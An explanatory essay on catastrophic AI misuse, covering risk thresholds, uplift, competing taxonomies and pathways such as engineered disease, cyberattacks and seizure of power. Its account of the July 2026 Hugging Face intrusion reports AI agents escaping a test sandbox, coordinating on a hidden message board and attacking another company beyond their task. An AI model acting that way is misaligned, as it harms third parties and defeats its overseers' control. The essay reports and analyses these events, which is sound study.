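# Catastrophic and Global-Scale Misuse of Advanced AI: The Evidence and the Foresight Methods for Reducing It

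## What counts as AI misuse on a global scale

A person or group misuses AI when they use it to cause harm deliberately, or when they recklessly accept harm in pursuit of another aim. Much of this misuse is ordinary crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images among the documented uses. Catastrophic misuse is the extreme end of the same range, such as using AI to help start an epidemic, disable the infrastructure of several countries, build weapons, manipulate whole populations or seize control of a state. Nobody has yet used AI to do any of this on the scale of a global catastrophe.

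The main concern is general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions in biology. Its useful and harmful abilities are largely the same. A system that writes working code can help someone write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Access is also wide, with at least 700 million people using the leading systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues.

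### Where misuse ends

Whether a harm counts as misuse depends on intent. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the routes to severe harm by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do something harmful against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing one person's conduct or one system's controls would not have prevented the harm.

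The definition at the head of this section is wider than the DeepMind one in two respects. First, it drops the condition that the user acts against the developer's wishes. That condition would exclude some of the gravest cases, in which a government or a company's leaders build their own model to hold on to power illegally. Second, it includes recklessness. Extortionists who release self-spreading malware may want only money, but if they foresee that hospitals will lose their systems and go ahead anyway, the resulting deaths count as misuse. If a firm caused the same deaths through a fault it never foresaw, that would be an accident. Telling the two apart depends on what people knew beforehand, which outsiders can seldom establish.

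Separating misuse from misalignment also matters in practice, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a system that faithfully serves its user's goals will do so even if those goals are murderous. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this, but that many current ones plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

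Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real cases can also mix the categories, and they give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An event in July 2026 shows how hard the boundary can be to see from outside. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had broken into its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Such agents carry out long series of actions with little human oversight. The intruder got in through the process that handles uploaded datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company referred to an "attacker", notified law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the agents. Anyone classifying the event that week would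 reasonably have called it misuse.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own models. Staff had been testing them on a benchmark of hacking ability, and had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure the full extent of that ability. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet. The models found a flaw in the supporting software, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, then investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that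 about 700 agents had taken part, and that the agents had acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

That last finding rules out a mistake as Shah and colleagues define it, because they use a deliberately broad notion of what it is for a system to "know" something. People had told the models to exploit software inside a test, but not to attack another company. The incident was therefore misalignment, unless it counts as misuse under the recklessness clause, which is harder to rule out. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, and the company resumed testing in July after an outage that the agents had caused. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. If that is right, they did not knowingly accept the harm.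 But the account is the company's own, and Wijk and colleagues left the earlier training incidents out of their inquiry.

The intrusion is good evidence of the AI capability available for misuse. A person who wanted to break into such a company could direct a system of similar ability to do it, and OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach that level soon. The incident doesn't show how many people would want to do this.

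### How large a catastrophe

Shah and colleagues define severe harm only as harm large enough to "significantly harm humanity". Researchers who ask experts for a probability need a more precise threshold, and the thresholds they have chosen vary enormously. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and practised forecasters, used a threshold of more than 100,000 deaths. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a threshold that a risk could cross in any of several ways. Their paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer anonymously in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity, used the highest threshold.

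| Study | What counts as a catastrophe | Deaths, as a multiple of the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | More than 100,000 deaths | 1 |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | More than 1 million deaths, or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 10 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | About 800 million deaths | 8,000 |

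Probabilities given against these thresholds answer different questions. Let *D* be the number of deaths from the worst AI-enabled attack in a given period. An attack that kills 800 million people has also killed more than a million, and more than 100,000, so anyone whose beliefs are consistent must hold that

P(*D* > 100,000) ≥ P(*D* > 1 million) ≥ P(*D* > 800 million).

Two forecasters who agree completely can therefore report very different probabilities if they use different thresholds. Converting between their estimates requires knowing how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. A common assumption for disasters is a power law, in which P(*D* > *x*) is proportional to *x*^(−α). An attack above the highest threshold is then about 89 times less likely than one above the lowest if α is 0.5, and 8,000 times less likely if α is 1. Nobody can say which conversion is more accurate,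 because there have been no AI-enabled catastrophes from which to estimate α.

Another difficulty is that the alternative criteria in the Delphi threshold are not equivalent. A cyberattack that costs 120 billion dollars and kills nobody qualifies, but an epidemic that kills 300,000 people qualifies only if its economic or social damage is large enough. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line they use for comparison.

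The period a forecast covers matters as much as the size of the harm. A constant chance of 1 per cent a year comes to 4.9 per cent over five years and 53 per cent over seventy-five. The Delphi experts looked five years ahead, to late 2030, and gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in that time. The tournament's forecasters looked ahead to the end of the century and put human extinction from AI at roughly 3 per cent. These estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different outcomes over different periods.

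Not all such figures concern misuse alone. The Delphi study separates people's use of AI as a weapon from dangerous capabilities, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Reading the figure for dangerous capabilities as a probability of misuse would overstate what the experts meant.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The death toll from an attack depends on much more than the weapon. Disaster scholars divide risk into components, which Nathaniel Cooke sets out in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The hazard is the thing that could cause destruction, exposure is the people and things within its reach, and vulnerability is how prone they are to harm when it strikes. Cooke adds adaptive capacity, the skills and resources people have for coping, and response, what they do just before, during and after the event. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard,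 a village's location in an earthquake zone is its exposure, and its badly built houses are its vulnerability.

In a deliberate epidemic, the hazard is the pathogen, exposure is the number of people it can reach, and vulnerability includes missing immunity and overstretched hospitals. AI could affect all three. It might help an attacker produce a hazard, or increase exposure, for instance if many countries run essential services on the same AI system. It could also strengthen the response by speeding up the search for a vaccine.

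People sometimes write the scheme as a multiplication, but Cooke cautions against putting numbers into it. The components overlap, and the model comes from the study of natural disasters, which don't target vulnerable people. An attacker can look for the place where people are most exposed and least prepared, so in cases of misuse the hazard partly depends on the vulnerability.

Cooke also imagines eco-terrorists, angered by climate change and radicalised by AI-generated misinformation, who release engineered pathogens at airports while dysfunctional governments fail to respond. He asks whether the resulting extinction would be "from synthetic biology". The same question applies to AI, and a sensible answer would estimate how much AI contributed.

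### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success at a task when AI is added to the tools they already have. If *p* is the chance of success with a search engine, textbooks and ordinary software, and *p*′ is the chance with AI as well, the uplift is *p*′ − *p*. Some researchers prefer the ratio *p*′/*p*, which can give a very different impression. For example, a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 is a tenfold increase, but a difference of only 0.009 percentage points.

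Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. Uplift is one part of it, and possibly the smaller part. Suppose that *n* attackers a year would try something without AI and *n*′ would try with it. The expected number of additional successes is

*n*′*p*′ − *np* = *n*(*p*′ − *p*) + (*n*′ − *n*)*p*′.

The first term on the right is uplift for people who would have tried anyway, and the second comes from people whom AI draws in. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises attempts from 10 to 30 a year and the chance that each succeeds from 1 to 2 per cent. Expected successes then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 a year. Uplift for the original ten attempts accounts for 0.1 of that increase. The other 0.4 comes from the newcomers, and an experiment that measured only uplift would miss it, however accurate the measurement.

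An assessment of AI's effect on cybersecurity should also count its use in defence. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually take days. The safety filters on commercial models blocked the analysis, so it had to use an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it. Safeguards that hinder attackers can evidently hinder defenders too. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cybersecurity.

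A claim about marginal risk is also incomplete without a baseline. A new model may add substantial risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with the models already in circulation. Using the second baseline, a developer could truthfully report almost no added risk for each of ten successive models while the total risk climbed.

### Forecasts, foresight and the missing event

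A forecast assigns a probability or a value to a defined future event. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them. Bengio and colleagues used both to assess where AI may stand by 2030. They developed capability forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and used four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. One can check a forecast once its date has passed. A scenario is not meant to predict the likely outcome, and is useful if people who have thought it through are better prepared. Forecasting and foresight also inform each other. For example, Shah and colleagues propose using forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability to decide when safeguards must be ready.

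Both kinds of work face the same obstacle, because the event of interest has never occurred. The roughly four years without a catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared are weak evidence that the risk is low. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, they are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 53 per cent. Other evidence makes that figure implausible, and hardly anyone believes the chance is so high. The years are also not alike, since the systems of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022. Governments must still decide what to do, and Bengio and colleagues call their position an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave societies unprotected.

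The remaining evidence is indirect. Taxonomies list possible harms, and causal analysis traces the steps by which an attacker might go from intention to mass casualties. Controlled experiments can measure uplift, but only on tasks that are safe to set, which excludes the attack itself. Records of actual misuse show what people have tried, but only in cases that somebody noticed and that fell well short of catastrophe. Expert panels and probability forecasts provide informed opinion about the catastrophe itself. Quantitative models combine such inputs into estimates of deaths and losses, and carry over the errors in each. Foresight methods include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of new threats), written scenarios, role-play exercises and pre-mortems, in which a group assumes that a failure has happened and works back to its causes. These methods can expose a gap in a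 country's defences without an estimate of the attack's probability.

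## How taxonomies classify AI misuse

A taxonomy of risk is a set of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. Governments and AI companies can use one as a checklist, because people easily overlook a danger that has no name. It also helps them divide the work, since stopping a cyberattack and stopping an epidemic usually require different people. People can judge a taxonomy by whether it helps them notice dangers and choose remedies, but they can't prove it right or wrong, because it contains no predictions.

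The published schemes differ mostly because they started from different questions. One sorts misuse by the kind of security an attacker threatens. Others focus on what causes the harm or how the catastrophe ends.

### Digital, physical and political security

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) divided security into three domains in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, using a scheme they developed from a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Digital security covers cyberattacks, physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, and political security covers surveillance, propaganda and deception. They thought the political threats were most worrying in authoritarian states but also endangered truthful debate in democracies.

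Within each domain, they expected AI to change the threats in three ways. First, existing threats would expand, because AI could do work that otherwise takes skilled human labour. When attacks need less skilled labour, more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. Tailoring each message takes time, so the criminal has to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. Automation weakens that trade-off by reducing the time each tailored message takes.

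New threats would also appear, because AI lets attackers do things they could not manage unaided, such as direct a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. Attackers could also exploit weaknesses in defenders' AI systems, for instance by corrupting their training data. Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Expansion adds marginal risk through more attempts and perhaps more success. If attacks are hard to trace, there could be still more attempts, since an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

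Brundage and colleagues counted only cases in which someone uses or compromises an AI system intending to undermine another's security. They left out indirect dangers, such as unrest after mass unemployment and conflicts that escalate uncontrollably because autonomous weapons act too fast. They considered these dangers urgent but outside their subject. Their definition also excludes a developer who recklessly publishes a dangerous model without wishing anyone harm.

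Researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped write the 2018 report, and the centre has apparently since produced another. In June 2026 Anadolu, a Turkish news agency, reported that the new report treats cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate danger. The other concerns Anadolu lists are disinformation, biological and chemical agents, military uses, and AI agents that act with little supervision. AI agents are the main addition to the 2018 domains, although they are a means of attack that could be used in any of them.

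Anadolu's story gives no title or authors for the new report. Its list of likely culprits, which are criminals, terrorist groups and hostile states, closely matches the wording that CRASSH, a humanities and social science centre at Cambridge, used to announce the 2018 report. The story is therefore weak evidence that the centre has a new classification.

### Misuse as one cause among several

A taxonomy based on attackers cannot classify a catastrophe that nobody intends. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wanted to cover all the main sources of catastrophe, so *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts them by cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause. An AI race is a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and militaries to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents and security failures inside the organisations that build or use AI, and rogue AI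 is the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

Acts that most people would call misuse fall into several of these categories. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism, propaganda and mass surveillance under malicious use, autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the AI race, and the theft of a model by criminals under organisational risks. The split is practical because the remedies differ. Against malicious use they recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers. Restricted access would do little about a defence ministry that has its own model, and for military competition they recommend international coordination.

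They also treat recklessness as a danger comparable to malice. Their example is a research team that publishes an AI system for biology, hoping to speed up medicine, although others could adapt it to make weapons. When many groups hold similar systems, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everybody. Suppose that 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

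Bengio and colleagues use a shorter list of causes in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime and fraud, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, lists fabricated information and incorrect code among the malfunctions. Systemic risks come from the wide adoption of AI and include its effects on labour markets and human autonomy. These categories separate terrorism from faulty software, but malicious use includes both a teenager's deepfake and an engineered epidemic. Because the categories sort risks by cause rather than severity, a reader who wants only the catastrophic cases has to pick them out.

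*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) rates severity separately. It also moves competition from the list of causes to a list of amplifiers, which includes accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures. This seems better for classifying misuse, because a race between two developers is not itself an attack, but it can lead one of them to release a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready.

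### A catalogue of other people's risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that other researchers and organisations have described, more than 1,600 of them according to Grey and Segerie. Its compilers classify each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm arises during development or after deployment, and whether anyone intends it. These distinctions separate deliberate poisoning of training data from a deliberate attack with a finished model, which a single misuse category would combine.

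The repository's 24 subdomains sort the same material by subject. Saeri and colleagues used 24 such categories in their Delphi study, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* names several that bear on misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and disinformation and influence. Another is the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common body of fact. A successful disinformation campaign could cause this loss, so the campaign and its result can fall into different categories.

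A catalogue this large is useful for finding risks that a shorter list omits. The number of entries for a risk is a poor measure of its danger, though, because authors can describe a familiar risk many times and a neglected one only once.

### Sorting by outcome

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts catastrophes by how they end. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Martin considers only existential catastrophes, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and counts as misuse any that result mainly from human decisions. This definition covers far more than deliberate or reckless harm. In one scenario, AI companions and entertainment become so addictive that society breaks down, though the companies selling them wanted only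 their customers' attention.

The scheme began with a 2019 survey in which researchers divided their probability among five kinds of AI catastrophe and "other". The median for "other" was 20 per cent, which suggests that the named categories left out a good deal. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale that went up to 7. Martin used their descriptions of the missing cases to redraw the categories.

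The result is a decision tree. If humanity dies out through weapons used in an AI-driven war, the category is War. If it dies out because people use AI-driven weapons in some other setting, such as terrorism, or because ordinary AI systems have made civilisation too fragile, the category is Decay. If people survive under a permanent social order that is plainly horrible, the category is Totalitarianism. The last category, non-anthropocentric disasters, covers futures that look tolerable but fall far short of what was possible.

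Martin judges War the biggest threat, with high severity and moderate plausibility. Decay is more plausible but less severe, and Totalitarianism is severe but less plausible. Martin acknowledges that these ratings rest on intuition, so they are more useful for choosing research topics than for estimating risk.

Sorting misuse by outcome shows that a measure against one catastrophe may make another more likely, which sorting by cause can hide. Governments might need much more surveillance to stop terrorists from making AI-designed weapons, and could then use it for other purposes until it supported a permanent dictatorship. Hendrycks and colleagues place both the terrorist and the surveillance state under malicious use, whereas in Martin's tree they lead to different catastrophes.

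### Seven dimensions and a path to harm

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) keeps the familiar categories but describes each by its position on seven dimensions. Chin compares this with psychiatry, where clinicians have combined diagnoses with measures of separate traits. The table lists the dimensions and Chin's entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons made with AI.

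| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Entry for CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intended or unintended harm | Intentional |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or both together | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single-agent |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Linear |
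| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved in the activity, or to outsiders | Internalised |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order |

The purpose of classifying harms by their features is to match remedies to those features. If a harm is intentional, for instance, a developer can check who its customers are and watch for malicious use, whether the customer wants a pathogen or a computer virus. Chin classifies cyberattacks the same way as CBRN weapons except in the entity category, because an AI system might carry out a cyberattack without human help.

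Some entries are hard to accept. An epidemic mostly kills people who had no part in making the pathogen, so its reach should be external by Chin's own definition. Of the 42 entries for the six risks, 9 are "variable". The text and the summary table also differ on two entries for gradual loss of control, the slow erosion of human influence as AI spreads through society. Chin accepts that the dimensions are subjective, and these cases suggest that two careful people could fill in the table quite differently.

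The second half of Chin's method follows a risk from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. In the biological case, a developer builds and releases a biological design tool, which is AI software that helps scientists design biological molecules or organisms. Chin calls this capability the hazard, whereas in Cooke's scheme the hazard would be the pathogen. A malicious person then uses the tool to help design, produce and release a biological agent. The agent's release is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequences.

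Laying out the steps shows where people could intervene. A developer could limit the tool's abilities before release, and health authorities could make an epidemic less likely or less severe. Chin compares the path with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had specialised knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. The concern is that AI might enable someone with less knowledge to carry out a similar attack. Chin does not estimate how likely that is, and each path in the paper is one scenario among many.

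### One pathogen in three taxonomies

If AI helps design a pathogen and an epidemic follows, the event's classification depends on details that would matter little to the victims. The table applies the definitions of three schemes to four versions of this scenario.

| What happens | Hendrycks and colleagues | Martin | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release the pathogen, 10 million people die and society recovers | Malicious use | Outside the scheme | CBRN |
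| Terrorists release it and humanity dies out | Malicious use | Decay | CBRN |
| A state releases it in an AI-driven war and humanity dies out | Malicious use or AI race | War | CBRN, possibly with geopolitical risk |
| An AI system makes and releases it against its operators' wishes and humanity dies out | Rogue AI | Outside the scheme, as an AI takeover | Sudden loss of control |

The first two rows differ only in the number of deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues classify both epidemics the same way, and so does Chin, whose threshold for a catastrophe is roughly several million deaths. Martin's scheme would exclude the smaller epidemic unless governments responded to it with permanent and oppressive surveillance, which would put it under Totalitarianism.

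Martin's taxonomy clearly classifies the case in the third row, but the one by Hendrycks and colleagues does not. They discuss state biological weapons programmes alongside bioterrorism, but their account of military competition would also fit a weapon that a government built because it feared a rival. The classification affects the remedy, since the first would suggest controls on access and the second a treaty.

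The last row is the only one in which nobody misuses AI, but the weapon may be the same as in a case of misuse. Chin, for example, describes AI-made biological weapons as part of a sudden loss of control. A government that planned by category could assign biological attacks by people and by AI to separate teams, although vaccines and disease surveillance would help against both. For people preparing hospitals, engineered pathogens are a more useful category than misuse.

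Brundage and colleagues would presumably put the attack under physical security. But their summary of that domain is about drones, vehicles and other machines, so someone using it as a checklist in 2018 could easily have missed attacks that use disease.

### What a single category leaves out

Most of these schemes give little attention to misuse by states. The four headings for malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* do not include the seizure of power. Chin reports a similar gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company could test a model for every risk on that list without testing whether it would help a president cancel an election and arrest the opposition.

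Bengio thinks such dangers get too little attention. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, he mentioned politicians who might use AI to strengthen their hold on power against opponents, and companies that might use it to build or preserve monopolies. He was speaking as a researcher, not as chair of the international report.

One earlier taxonomy that Chin surveys separates criminal from state weaponisation. There is a good case for this distinction because customer checks and access controls depend on an honest provider and a government that enforces the law, so they offer no protection when either is the attacker.

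Combined risks are harder to classify. Martin imagines a rogue state backing hackers who attack an enemy's banks in retaliation for an earlier cyberattack. Their virus spreads through a worldwide network of AI systems and cuts off tens of millions of people from their money and essential services. Martin classifies this scenario as Decay, though it begins as a hostile act between states and does most of its damage because systems far from the target are fragile. Grey and Segerie describe another combination, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training and produces a misaligned system. The attacker commits the misuse, but the system may later cause harm in ways the attacker never chose.

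Overlap also affects the arithmetic. If *A* and *B* are catastrophes in two categories, the probability of at least one is

P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

Suppose that two risks each have a probability of 10 per cent. The chance of at least one occurring is 20 per cent if they can never occur together, but only 10 per cent if they are two descriptions of the same events. The press release for the Delphi study, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), therefore cautions against combining the probabilities of the study's 24 risks into one figure.

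Labelling each event by attacker, means, intent and outcome, and counting it only once, would be better than forcing it into one category. Both methods avoid double counting, but a single category would hide how these features combine.

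## How each form of misuse could reach global scale

Most attacks stay local because the harm stops growing when the attacker stops. Omar Mateen killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. It would take more than 2,000 such attacks to pass 100,000 deaths, the lowest threshold researchers use for a catastrophe. Chemical weapons tend to have the same limit. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with scientists among its members and hundreds of millions of dollars, released the nerve agent sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people according to Peter Bergen, who studies terrorism (CTC Sentinel, 2026), or 14 according to other accounts. Sarin does not pass from one victim to the next, so the cult could kill only the people it exposed directly.

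An attack can become global if something other than the attacker's effort carries it further. A contagious disease spreads from person to person, and malware can copy itself between computers that run the same software. In a war, each side's response may provoke a larger one. Whoever controls a state can have its institutions carry out an order across the whole country. Manipulation works more slowly, through many small changes in what people believe.

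| Form of misuse | Who might attempt it | Steps that must all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | A terrorist group, a lone expert or a state | Obtain a contagious pathogen, produce it, release it, and have it spread faster than health authorities can respond |
| Cyberattack | A state or a criminal group | Find a flaw in widely used software, break in, spread before defenders fix the flaw, and keep essential services down |
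| Weapons and war | A government or its armed forces | Start or exploit a crisis, use force, and draw a response that escalates to weapons of mass destruction |
| Seizure of power | A head of state, military commanders or the leaders of an AI company | Gain control of powerful AI, neutralise the people who could resist, secure obedience, and hold on to it |
| Manipulation | A government, a political movement or a company | Reach a large audience, change its beliefs, keep them changed, and turn them into harmful action |

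### Disease

A contagious pathogen can keep spreading without further action by the attacker. If each infected person infects *R* others on average and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to *R*^*g* new cases in round *g* of infection. When *R* is 2, the twentieth round contains more than a million new cases. An outbreak with an *R* of 0.9 dies out after about ten cases on average. Anthrax rarely passes between people, which helps explain why the 2001 letters killed five people rather than thousands.

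AI might ease the early steps. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that none of the best-known attackers used a contagious agent, and he thinks they could not make or obtain one. He fears that a model could guide a person of average ability through the work over weeks or months, correcting mistakes. Help with planning might matter too. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim attributes Aum Shinrikyo's low death toll partly to poor planning of the release.

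Laboratory skill is harder to supply. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. When the Soviet Union tried to produce an anthrax weapon at a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff had detailed protocols and samples but could not make it. Scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon had to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took another three years. Some of the missing knowledge is held by whole teams, so no single expert could pass it on. On this view, a chatbot's advice has the same gap as other written instructions, and a novice cannot tell when it is wrong.

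Unlike an arsenal, a contagious disease might not need industrial production. This only partly weakens the comparison, because the Soviet plants had similar trouble with smallpox, which is contagious.

Amodei expects AI to help across the whole process of an attack, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects most of the later steps to stay hard. If, for example, an attack has six independent steps, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 0.07 per cent chance (0.3⁶). AI that made one step certain would raise this only to 0.24 per cent, which is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to assessing only the pathogen's design. But AI that raised three of the steps to 90 per cent would bring the overall chance to about 2 per cent, 27 times the original figure.

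Defenders can intervene before or after a release. Companies that make genetic material to order could refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei points out that American federal law does not require them to check orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls, which force secret programmes to improvise with ill-matched equipment, and inspections, which can make them stop work and move. After a release, early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and vaccines could lower *R*, and the outbreak shrinks once *R* falls below 1.

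### Ability and motive

An easier attack is dangerous only if somebody wants to carry it out, and Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that in a large enough population somebody will want to. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

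Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to suppress the secret, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it. Extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce.

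Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, well above the threshold of 800 million used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

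The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably last no more than a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

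Amodei's argument explains why the able and the willing have seldom been the same people, and why AI might change that. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and much to lose. The people most eager to kill strangers usually lack the discipline and skill. In a population of *N* people,

number both able and willing = *N* × P(able) × P(willing | able).

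Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in a country of 100 million can make a biological weapon and that one in a million of them would want to. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. Suppose also that one in 100,000 of the general population, or 1,000 people, would want to. If AI gave 1 per cent of those 1,000 people the ability, the expected number of attackers would rise to about 10, a thousandfold increase.

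Nobody knows how many people in the United States could already misuse viral genomes. Olvera asked two experts for estimates in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with industry included. The other estimated only 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised experiments at night.

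The historical record gives some reason to doubt the threat. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. The practitioners she interviewed think biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. Attackers cannot time or aim an epidemic, or protect their own side without giving the plan away. For almost any purpose, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. Bergen also finds that terrorists prefer simple methods, with good reason. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed about ten times as many people as died from the anthrax letters, for which the FBI held Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher, responsible.

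American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, and almost none of the graduates attack anyone. This is good evidence that people with advanced biological skills seldom want to use them to harm others, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people who already want to kill acquired those skills.

Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen reports that it produced only crude chemical weapons. These groups had the motive but lacked the ability, so their failures support both Amodei's premise and his critics' point about practical obstacles.

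Amodei may also overstate how rarely ability and motive occur together. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. Every mastermind had a degree, and the most popular subject was engineering. Few engineers can grow a virus, but Amodei believes that models without safeguards may be close to guiding someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. If so, the people to worry about include organised, patient extremists as well as disturbed loners.

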